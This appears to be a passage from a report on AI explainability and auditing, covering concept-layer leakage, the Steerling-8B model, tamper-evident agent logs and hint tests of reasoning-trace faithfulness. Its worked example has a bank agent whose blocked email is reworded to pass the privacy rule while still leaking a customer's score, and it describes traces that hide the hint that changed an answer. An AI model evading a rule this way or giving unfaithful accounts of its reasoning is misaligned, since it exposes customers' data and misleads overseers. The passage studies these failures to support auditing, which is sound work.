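Another of their experiments shows what happens when one concept is missing. Three independent yes-or-no facts determined the answer, which was "yes" if at least two of them were true. The model had named units for only two. The researchers measured its AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. When the two known facts agree, they settle the answer, and when they disagree, everything depends on the third. A random "yes" and a random "no" both fall into the second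 group a quarter of the time, and the model can then only guess, so the best possible AUC is

1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

A network trained on the two correct labels reached exactly this figure. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because joint training had encoded the third fact in the units named after the other two. Adding a spare, unnamed unit didn't solve the problem, because it did not reliably encode the third fact and sometimes held information about the named ones.

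Parisini and colleagues describe how this could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may encode that information in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

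Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal any of this. In one test on synthetic images, two models scored 100 per cent on both the concepts and the final task. The researchers then replaced every estimated concept with its correct value. The first model lost no accuracy, but the second fell 67 percentage points short of what its second stage could achieve when trained on correct concepts. The models' settings differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

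To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues calculate how much more a concept's estimated value reveals about the result than its correct value does:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the result. Across eight datasets, models with higher scores tended to lose more accuracy under intervention, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

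Rounding every concept to yes or no removes the decimals that can leak extra information, but it can also make the model less accurate. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that such models were much less accurate before any corrections than the paper's own models, which limit leakage in a different way, and improved more slowly when people corrected only a few concepts. Representing each concept by a vector of numbers improves accuracy but allows more leakage.

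Another solution is to put the missing information in a separate channel that is openly labelled as unnamed. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the maximum achievable from correct concepts alone, but exempts models with such a side channel because they can legitimately exceed that limit. An explanation can then at least include how much of a prediction came from unnamed information.

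A log can be accurate and still hide leakage. The bank could record "rising debt: 0.7137" correctly, and an auditor could reproduce the sum exactly, even if the final digits encoded the applicant's postcode.

### Steerling-8B and its library of concepts

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The model has 8 billion parameters and generates text by diffusion. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills in its most confident predictions first, rather than always working from left to right.

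Nobody could write a list of concepts for general text by hand, so Madsen and colleagues built a pipeline called Atlas to do it:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and style. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. A language model rated how coherent each cluster was, and the researchers discarded about 17,000.
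3. A language model gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description. The researchers then merged near-duplicates, leaving over 33,000 concepts.
4. They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts, and used it to label about 11 billion passages containing 1.5 trillion tokens.

This removes most of the labour of naming concepts in advance, but they still have to be named. The library was fixed before training and reflects the documents it came from, so 38 per cent of its concepts belong to science. The labels are also rough. A language model rated how well they suited passages that the labelling model had not seen, and the average rating was 2.94 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, which means the concept is at least minimally present.

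The paper gives several different concept counts, which measure different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 33,606 | Named concepts for subject matter |
| 33,732 | All named labels, including about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment |
| About 101,000 | Unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself, at three for each named label |
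| Over 100,000 | The vocabulary of named and unnamed concepts together, which comes to about 135,000 |
| At most 160 | Concepts used for any one output score, of which up to 32 are named and 128 unnamed |

Madsen and colleagues sometimes also use 33,732 for the subject concepts alone.

The concept layer sits just before the model's last step. In an ordinary language model, the earlier layers produce a vector h for each position, and the last step turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits the vector into three parts:

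h = k̂ + û + ε

The part k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, and û is a similar sum for unnamed ones. The residual ε is whatever remains. Since the last step only multiplies and adds, the score of a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the vector for that token. Each named concept's share can be calculated separately. If the token "overdraft" scores 9.0, the model might have got 3.0 from named concepts such as "consumer debt", 4.5 from unnamed ones and 1.5 from the residual.

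The model learns to predict text, to match the concept labels, and to make the unnamed part account for what the named part leaves out. A further penalty discourages overlap between the two parts. To limit leakage, the researchers at first often fed the correct labels into the last step instead of the model's own estimates, then gradually stopped doing so.

### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. Its share falls as models grow, because the library stays the same size. The share is about 89 per cent in a model of 10 million parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would be below 1 per cent in the largest current models.

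The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged 57.8 per cent, which left Steerling-8B with a relative gap of about 11 per cent. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3). After training to follow instructions, the gap grew to 26 per cent, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6 per cent on a partly different set of six tests and five comparable models averaging 45.4.

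These models differ in their training data and methods as well as in computing power, so the gaps between them don't measure the concept layer's effect on performance. To measure that effect, the researchers trained series of smaller models with and without the layer, over three orders of magnitude of computing power, using both diffusion models and ordinary models that generate text from left to right. The layer caused a small, fixed shift in how performance improved with scale, rather than a loss that grew with scale. The concept measures also improved in larger runs.

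The library takes up most of the smallest models' parameters, which makes those models look worse and improvement with scale look steeper than it probably is. Allowing for this, the researchers predicted a loss of 2.61 for the full-size model and measured 2.72, where lower is better. There is good evidence that the performance penalty stays modest over the range they tested, but at 8 billion parameters the evidence rests on extrapolation and on comparisons with other groups' models.

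The loss in performance would also have been larger without the residual. In a trial with smaller models, the researchers removed it so that every prediction had to pass through the named and unnamed concepts, but performance fell enough that they put it back. Even with 135,000 concepts, the residual carried some useful information that the concepts did not.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

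Language models invented the names in the library, so the researchers tested whether people would recognise what the names referred to. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people tried to name the concepts from these lists alone, giving 303 responses. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses, and called the words borderline in 27 per cent and incoherent in 17 per cent.

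In a second round, eight people rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names people wrote in the first round averaged 3.50. Deliberately wrong names for similar concepts averaged 2.72 and 2.08. On this small sample, the model's names were at least as good as the human ones.

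But the words came from labelled passages, not from inside Steerling-8B, so the study supports the names in the library but doesn't show that the model's unit for "consumer debt" represents only consumer debt. In a separate, more direct test, the researchers took a sample of concepts and found the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most. A language model then rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.81 out of 5 after instruction training.

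The researchers also measured how much of each score comes from the concept layer rather than the residual. They ignored plus and minus signs and calculated

(named + unnamed) / (named + unnamed + residual).

The result was 87.6 per cent for the base model and 89.3 per cent after instruction training. Both figures include unnamed concepts, so they are only upper limits on the average share of a prediction that named concepts explain in human terms. The true share could be far lower. In the "overdraft" example, the concept layer supplies 83 per cent of the score, but named concepts supply only 33 per cent.

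The separation between named and unnamed concepts also got worse in the last stage of training, when the measure of overlap (lower is better) rose from 1.55 to 2.86. This measure detects only linear relationships, and Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that information can leak between uncorrelated concepts.

### What an exact decomposition proves

The three parts of a score add up exactly because Madsen and colleagues define the residual as h minus the other two parts. The sum would be just as exact if the concepts were useless. For example, an untrained concept layer might split the 9.0 for "overdraft" into 0.1, 0.2 and 8.7. To judge the quality of a decomposition, a reader therefore also needs to know how large the residual is and whether the names are right. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a decomposition can be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", and much of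 their training method aims to prevent this.

Exactness does provide a reliable account of the last step. If someone halves a concept's value in the concept layer and leaves the other parts alone, they can calculate the effect on every token's score in advance. Exactness also helps with contrastive questions. To find out why the model wrote "overdraft" rather than "mortgage", the bank can subtract each concept's contribution to the score for "mortgage" from its contribution to the score for "overdraft". "Consumer debt" might contribute equally to both scores and cancel out, as the applicant's income did in the comparison with her brother.

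A unit can have a misleading name even when its contribution is calculated exactly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit named "sports" that also encodes gender. The calculation would correctly predict the effect of changing the unit, but a reader of the explanation would not know that gender was involved.

The decomposition also does not show how the model arrived at the concepts. Suppose Steerling-8B drafts a note on the applicant's complaint, and "temporary employment" contributes heavily to a sentence about her prospects. The sum shows that the concept mattered, but not whether the model inferred it from the word "locum", from her varied earnings or from something irrelevant. That inference takes place in the many layers that produced h, which are as opaque as in any other language model.

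One of the researchers' own tests shows how much can happen in those layers. Near the end of the main training run, they tried to steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to its earlier layers. For about a third of the concepts they tried, the matching unit in the concept layer stayed near zero however strongly they steered, while the decomposition remained exact. The model became easier to steer after they trained it to respond to such changes.

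Madsen and colleagues write that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". They promise answers to particular questions and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They also offer a way to trace Steerling-8B's output back to the words in the prompt, by measuring how the score changes as each word moves from a mask to its real value. Using a mask is more meaningful than inserting random words because the model learned during training to treat a mask as missing information. But the result is an estimate, and it connects the prompt to the output without describing the steps between them. The system can also find similar passages in the training data, but the researchers say that similarity doesn't show that a passage caused the output.

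This reply is reasonable as long as anyone using the model makes an equally narrow claim. The bank could defend saying "these concepts raised the score of this word", but it would go well beyond the evidence if it said "these are the model's reasons for its view of the complaint".

The concept layer makes the record much smaller. At about 6 bytes for each active concept, 160 concepts take roughly 1 KB per token, or 10 MB for an output of 10,000 tokens. Storing one activation vector per layer took 13 GB in the earlier example, which used a larger network. The bank could keep 10 MB for every complaint, along with the size of the residual for each token. It would still have to keep the prompt and the model, because explaining where a concept came from requires examining the earlier layers.

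## Logging language-model agents: their actions and their written reasoning

Most language models have no concept layer like Steerling-8B's. If the bank's complaint agent runs on an ordinary model, the bank can log the actions the agent takes and the text the model writes while working towards them. A well-designed log can record nearly all the actions, but how far the text explains them is much less certain.

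### One run, with and without the blocked email

An agent pursues a goal by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes such a system as a network of agents, tools, data sources and checkpoints. A tool is a function the agent can call through a structured interface, and a checkpoint is a point where the program pauses for a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts as a tool call any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, so looking up a file and sending an email are both actions.

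Suppose the refused applicant's letter of complaint also asks why the bank approved her brother. A complaints officer gives the letter to the agent, which then works through these steps:

| Time | Step | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Request | Officer 14 asks the agent to investigate the complaint and reply by email; letter attached |
| 10:02:19 | Database query | Agent requests the applicant's file and her brother's; database returns both, with scores of 580 and 690 |
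| 10:02:40 | Blocked email | Agent submits draft 1, which gives her brother's name and score; rule 7 (no named customer's data without permission) blocks it |
| 10:02:58 | Retry | Agent submits draft 2, which refers to "an applicant with your income and a score of 690"; it passes rule 7, and rule 9 (refusal letters need approval) holds it for a person |
| 10:09:30 | Approval | Officer 14 approves draft 2; email tool sends it |

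Draft 2 still reveals the brother's score, and the applicant will know whom the letter means because she asked about him. The officer saw only draft 2 and had no particular reason to be suspicious. An auditor who has both drafts can see that the agent removed the brother's name but left his score in. Without the entry for the blocked email, the run would look orderly, as if the agent had simply looked up the files, written a letter and waited for approval.

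Nian and colleagues use a similar example to show that if a log omits the blocked attempt, a reader can't tell a clean run from a retry that gets round a rule. The missing entry also contains the answer if the applicant asks why the letter mentions an unnamed person rather than her brother: the bank's software blocked the draft that named him.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor has to determine: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. They derive five conditions from these questions and propose two measurements for each condition.

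| Condition | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields available for each logged action |
| Coverage of the whole run | Share of phases in the log; amount of activity in the missing phases |
| Checkable policies | Share of policies the log can decide; time from a violation to its discovery |
| Attributable responsibility | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
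| Protected evidence | Level of protection; time needed to verify the record |

The measurements come in pairs because one figure can hide a serious gap. Suppose the bank counts four relevant actions in the run: the query, the two emails and the approval. If the log omits the blocked email, its coverage is 75 per cent. If it includes all four actions, its coverage is 100 per cent, even if the entry for the query gives only the time and the tool, without the request or the result. That entry has two of its four necessary fields, so if the other entries are complete, the average completeness is 87.5 per cent. Despite this high average, an auditor still can't tell whether the agent ever saw the brother's score.

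A phase is a stretch of the run with one purpose, such as checking a draft or waiting for approval. A log that misses one phase in ten has 90 per cent coverage whether that phase contained one step or 1,000, so Nian and colleagues also measure how much activity is missing. They acknowledge that the measurements don't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. The bank could solve this by logging the start and end of each phase. A run without blocked drafts would then contain the entry "checks finished, no blocks".

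A policy can be checked only if the log has every field the policy requires. Checking Rule 9 requires the time of approval, the time of sending and an identifier for the draft. Without the identifier, an officer's approval of one draft could be mistaken for approval of another. Software that blocks outgoing emails may not keep these fields.

Responsibility is usually spread across several people and programs. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. They argue that a valid credential is not enough, because someone must also have authorised the particular action for the task. The bank's agent may have permission to open any application file, but the officer never asked it to open the brother's.

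Their description of a tool call can serve as a template for a log entry. It consists of the chain of people and programs with authority, the operation, its target, its arguments, the permission granted, the time and session, and evidence of where the content behind the request came from. PROV can represent these links. For the database query, the entry would show that the brother's name came from the applicant's letter, not the officer's instructions.

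Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five conditions, but they don't formally prove that the list is complete. They also don't say what score is sufficient, and they haven't yet fully audited any single deployed system using all five. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist for finding gaps, such as a missing draft identifier, before the agent starts work.

### Hash chains and signatures

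Someone at the bank might want to remove the blocked email after the applicant complains again. Nian and colleagues rank protection against this on four levels:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; anyone with access can change an entry without detection |
| 1 | Append-only; nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing mathematically ties them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained; changing one entry breaks its link to the next |
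| 3 | Signed; an outsider can verify the entries without relying on the bank's system |

A hash function turns any text into a short number, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives the same number. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one used to calculate the fourth. But a hash chain alone doesn't stop them from hiding the change if they can rewrite the rest of the log, because recalculating every later hash would take a fraction of a second.

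Digital signatures make it much harder to change the log without being detected. The logging software signs each entry, or each batch of entries, with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee who changes an entry can't produce a new valid signature without the private key, so the bank should keep that key away from people who can edit the log, and from the agent itself if it can write files.

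If someone deletes the last two entries of a signed chain, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. The bank can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside auditor. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log can't show that nobody altered it before the signature. A signature also doesn't show that an entry is true or that the log is complete. If the software never recorded blocked emails, the first draft would be missing even though every signature was valid.

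This protection takes little computing time. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before the call runs. Aegis extracts the text in the call, checks it against policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool, the arguments, the output, the time and the decision in a signed hash chain.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1 per cent to that time. These figures don't include the time a person takes to approve a call. Aegis also raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, and each one could mean extra work for an officer.

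Aegis meets four of the five conditions directly but only partly meets the condition on responsibility, because it records the program that made the call and its session but not the full chain of authority behind the call. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all the evidence in their paper comes from tools they developed.

### When the log is missing

People often pass on an agent's output without its log. If the officer copies a paragraph from the agent's draft into a report, the report may not show which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method for recovering some of this information from the text. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts its choice of words according to a secret key, creating a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. An auditor with the register of keys can then look for these patterns.

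In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. The passages it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81.4 to 84.3 per cent, and it also recovered the order of the agents' passages well. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, however, its attribution score was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, which is higher than the 0 to 4.2 per cent for other methods but too low for an auditor to rely on when deciding which agent was responsible.

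The method can identify which agent wrote a passage, but it can't check a policy or repair an altered record. It also has to be set up in advance, because the software must insert the patterns while the agents are writing.

### Logging reasoning and rejected plans

In May 2026, AI developers, government institutes and academics from several countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety. They recommended that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with its reasoning traces. The traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. The group also recommended that developers give users a way to inspect what the agent did on their behalf.

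Current tracing standards are better suited to recording agents' actions than their written reasoning. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises records of how software runs, defines common names for agents' actions so that tools from different companies can share them. A trace here is a list of timed steps, such as calls to models and tools, not a reasoning trace. This format suits most of the Singapore advice on inputs, calls and outputs.

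Nian and colleagues find that many existing tools log an action but omit fields needed to reconstruct it, and rarely mark retries, approvals or handovers between agents as separate phases. They also note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The bank's trace would show that the agent read the brother's file before writing draft 1, but an auditor would have to infer that the file influenced the draft.

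Rejected plans are harder to log. A planner's search tree contains many of the options it rejected, because the program had to simulate them. A language model can drop a plan without writing anything about it or calling a tool. If the agent considered asking the brother for permission before it wrote draft 1, there may be no event to record. The bank could fill the log's field for rejected plans by requiring the model to list them, but it couldn't be sure that the list matched what the model had considered.

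### Why designers can list actions but not reasons

The bank can list the agent's possible actions in advance because it chooses the tools. An agent with only a database tool and an email tool can't transfer money. Each tool has a known set of arguments, so the schema can have a field for each argument. The bank may not be able to predict what an email will say, but the full text has to pass through the email tool before anyone receives it, and the logging software can copy it there.

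This works less well if one of the tools runs any code the agent writes. "Run code" is a single item on the list, but the code could delete a file or contact another company. The bank would then have to log both the code and the operations that result from it, such as each file changed, which the operating system can record. Some agents can also add tools or start other agents during a run. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that a separate program should control such changes within limits set in advance, and the changes could be logged at that point.

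An agent's reasons don't pass through an interface in this way. The bank's decision tree had three features, so its designers could list everything that might lead to a refusal. The agent reads letters, files and search results, and any sentence in them, or anything the model learned in training, might affect what it does. Luo and Leon-Garcia write that such agents are appealing because they can deal with situations nobody listed at design time. For the same reason, nobody can list in advance the considerations that will matter in those situations.

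The bank can add a "reason" field, but only the model can fill it in while the agent is running. The bank's log could score 100 per cent on all of Nian and colleagues' measurements of completeness and still not explain why the agent put the brother's score in draft 1. They therefore seem too optimistic in arguing that a sufficiently full record of each action makes a separate condition for interpretability largely unnecessary.

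### The hint test

The reasoning trace might supply the missing explanation. Before draft 1, the model might have written, "She asks about her brother. His higher score explains the difference, so I should include it." Text takes little space to store, so the bank could keep all of it. But it is hard to establish whether the trace is faithful, because normally nobody knows the model's true reason and can compare the trace with it.

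Researchers can get round this by planting a reason. The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed and now matches the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace names the hint as a reason for the answer.

The hint is the only deliberate difference between the two requests, so it is the likely cause of the changed answer. A trace that gives only reasons from chemistry for the new answer omits this likely cause.

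Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Four types of hint indicated that a professor favoured an answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that an automatic grader expected it, or that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. A fifth type placed the answer in data attached to the question. With these five types, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about a third. A sixth type only rearranged the options, and Young left it out of the comparison.

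In a few of these cases, the answer may have changed to match the hint by chance. Young asked each question only once without a hint, with the temperature set to 0, and identical requests can still produce different outputs at that setting. If the change was due to chance, a trace that didn't mention the hint would be correct. Repeating the questions without the hint would show how often answers change by chance.

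### Three ways to judge the same traces

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of judging whether the 10,276 traces from these runs, collected in February and March 2026, were faithful. A program searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", and counted 74.4 per cent of the traces as faithful. A combined method passed every trace that matched a pattern and sent the rest to a panel of three language models, for a total of 82.6 per cent. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, was the sole judge of every trace in the third method and counted 69.7 per cent as faithful.

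These averages conceal much larger differences between hints:

| Hint | Combined method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 97.3 per cent | 53.9 per cent |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6 per cent | 35.5 per cent |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 60.4 per cent | 69.9 per cent |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 80.6 per cent | 77.7 per cent |
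| The answer came from unauthorised access | 88.4 per cent | 79.4 per cent |

(Young's figures for the word search alone are inconsistent. Broken down by model they average about 74 per cent, but broken down by hint they average about 82.)

The methods disagree mainly because a trace can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. In one of Young's examples, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that this also leads to B. The word search counts the trace as faithful because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful because the trace presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. For the professor hints, the combined method passed 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened for only two.

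Young considers both readings defensible and doesn't say which method is correct. The stricter reading seems better for an explanation, though. The model gave a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so a trace that gives only the chemistry as the reason is misleading even if it mentions the professor. Similarly, the bank's agent could write that it had noted the brother's approval but judged the complaint on its merits, when the approval had changed the agent's conclusion.

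A stricter judge is not always more accurate. When the hint was in data attached to the question, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a trace that only called an answer consistent with the "expected format", a very vague reference to an answer key. Young had no human judgments to compare the methods with. All three methods judge only the text, so none can establish what happened inside the model.

The judging method can also change which of two models ranks higher. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, with 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 per cent under the combined method and 74.8 per cent under Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints, had reported 39 per cent for the same model. If a supplier tells the bank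 that its model's traces are 95 per cent faithful, the bank can conclude little from the figure unless it also knows which hints were used and how the traces were judged.

Using a rough keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing the hint, although a short answer may omit it because it omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a bank that logs only the agent's final message will lose many of the clues in the trace.

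### Which steps affect the answer

A trace might name the right reason and still contain pages of text that made no difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step. They stopped a trace at a given point, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the next step included:

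effect of a step = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, but this remark had no effect on this probability. It later made a similar remark, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent and led the model to its answer.

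Important steps made up only about 2 per cent of the reasoning steps that a small Qwen3 model, with its extended reasoning switched off, wrote for the mathematics problems used for testing. Language models asked to find these steps from the text did poorly, and even the best scored only about a ninth of what was achievable given the random variation in the measurements. Training raised their score to roughly half the achievable level on traces that led to wrong answers, but they reached only 10 to 20 per cent on traces that led to correct answers.

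Du and colleagues point out that a step may be logically necessary but have no measured effect, because the model would nearly always produce it again if it continued from the previous point. Their measure identifies the moments when the outcome was still uncertain and then changed. An auditor reading the trace of a routine complaint might correctly find no such moment.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated when a model had settled on the correct answer and compared this with when the answer appeared in its written reasoning. For the estimate, they used the logit lens, which converts intermediate values inside the model into a prediction of the next token. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two agreed on an average of 61.9 per cent of steps, with results ranging from 4 to 92 per cent for particular combinations of model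 and problem set.

In 58 per cent of the mismatches, the internal prediction had already stabilised, but the model went on writing as if it were still working towards an answer. Replacing the text of such steps hardly changed accuracy. This is good evidence that much of the later text was unnecessary for the answer, but it doesn't show that the text was false. A person may also have a correct hunch early and then spend time checking it. The measure would count such checking as a mismatch, because the answer had not yet appeared in the trace.

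### When the task needs the trace

Defenders of reasoning traces can reply that many of these problems were too easy. A model can answer an easy question without using what it writes, but when a question requires several intermediate results, it has to keep some of them in the text. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Emmons and others to support the view that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

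Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, offer evidence on both sides of whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changed, and compared accuracy with and without written reasoning. MiniMax-M2.5 could hardly classify the sentiment of film reviews without reasoning but was right about 90 per cent of the time with it. Deleting a sentence changed its answer 37 per cent of the time, which supports the view that its answers depend on the written reasoning.

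Kimi-K2.5 depended just as much on its reasoning for mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 2 per cent without reasoning to 96 per cent with it. But deleting any one sentence of the reasoning changed the answer only about 1 per cent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding", meaning that the model needs to write something but the steps are interchangeable.

That conclusion may go too far, because deleting one sentence at a time misses a reason when another would produce the same result. In the bank's small decision tree, the applicant's score guaranteed a refusal, and so did her income and job together. Removing either reason would have left the refusal unchanged, though both were real. Similarly, if a mathematics trace states a result twice, deleting one statement would leave the answer unchanged even if it depended on that result. Deleting both would be a fairer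 test.

The reply is probably right for parts of an agent's work. To compare two files opened at different times, the bank's agent has to keep the scores somewhere, most obviously in the model's context. An auditor can check such notes against the database entry. But the model may not need written reasoning to judge whether a complaint is justified, and its trace could then contain a plausible argument for a conclusion it would have reached without one. The bank can get some idea of which parts of the work depend on the trace by running the agent on old complaints with the reasoning switched off.

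The log should therefore keep the reasoning trace separate from the record of actions and label the trace as text written by the model. The entry for draft 1 can record as fact that the agent submitted the brother's score and that rule 7 blocked it. The sentence about why the score seemed relevant belongs in the trace, where an auditor can treat it as a lead.

A bank that rents its model may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the full trace mentions the brother once in several thousand words, a short summary could easily omit him, and the bank would have no way to check. The log needs a field showing whether it holds the full text or a summary. Otherwise, an auditor may take the brother's absence as evidence that he did not affect the decision.

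## Testing whether the explanations are correct and useful

Even with a careful log, the bank might send applicants explanations that are wrong, or be unable to answer what they ask. It can find out with a test in four steps:

1. Collect real questions that the designers of the log have not seen.
2. Count how many of them the record can answer.
3. Check those answers by replaying the decision or by changing the stated cause.
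4. See whether people act better with the explanations than without them.

A bank that skips the first two steps will test only the answers it already knows how to give.

### Forty questions

Old complaint letters and recorded phone calls are good sources of test questions. If the designers write the questions, they will tend to choose ones they designed the log to answer. The bank should finalize the log schema before anyone on the team reads the questions. If the designers then add a field because of what they read, they need new questions for the next test, just as developers test a model on data they did not use to train it.

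Suppose the bank collects 40 questions (the numbers here are invented). The record contains enough information to answer 31 of them, and 28 of those answers are correct.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the record can answer | 31 / 40 | 77.5 per cent |
| Correct answers among those | 28 / 31 | 90 per cent |
| Questions served | 28 / 40 | 70 per cent |

If the bank reports only the 90 per cent, nobody will learn that nine people got no answer. The bank could also raise that figure by answering fewer questions. If it answered only the ten easiest and got them all right, its accuracy would be 100 per cent, but only a quarter of the people who asked would get an answer.

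The unanswered questions are the most useful part of the result because they can reveal fields missing from the log. With only 40 questions, the 70 per cent answered is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 55 to 82 per cent. A test of this size is enough to find a missing field but not to choose between two log designs whose scores differ by a few percentage points.

### Changing the stated cause

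A replay can confirm a simple factual answer, such as that the estimated risk with a £500 spending limit was 26 per cent. To check a stated cause, the testers change it and run the stored model again. Suppose the bank uses the additive model and has told the applicant that her agency score of 580 led to the refusal. The testers replace it with her brother's 690 and change nothing else. Her estimated risk falls from 31 to 15 per cent and the system approves her, so the answer passes.

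This check can also reject a correct explanation. If the testers raise only her score, the small decision tree still returns a refusal because of her income and job. To show that the score alone was enough for a refusal, they have to keep it at 580 and vary everything else.

Only the recorded path, not either check, shows that the program never reached her score. The testers therefore have to decide what an answer claims before they mark it. Here, "your score ruled you out" is true, but "a higher score would have got you the card" and "we refused you after checking your score" are false.

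### Six methods and one prediction

Different post-hoc methods often explain the same prediction differently, which is an additional problem for testers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result.

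The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Suppose LIME ranks the applicant's top three features as score, income and time at address, while SHAP ranks them as income, score and job. The lists share two of their three features, so their feature agreement is 0.67. No feature has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is zero.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They applied the methods to models trained on court records, German loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the court records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings of the features. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan applications, perhaps because these had 20 features while the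 court records had seven. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

The results for photographs were more mixed. LIME and SHAP both divided each photograph into patches, and their rankings of the patches had a correlation of 0.90. But the rankings from two of the gradient methods, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

In a separate survey, the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

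Some of these conflicts may be less serious than they look. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods means little when they calculate different quantities. It recommends checking, before reporting a disagreement, that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, treat missing features the same way, and use enough samples to give accurate results.

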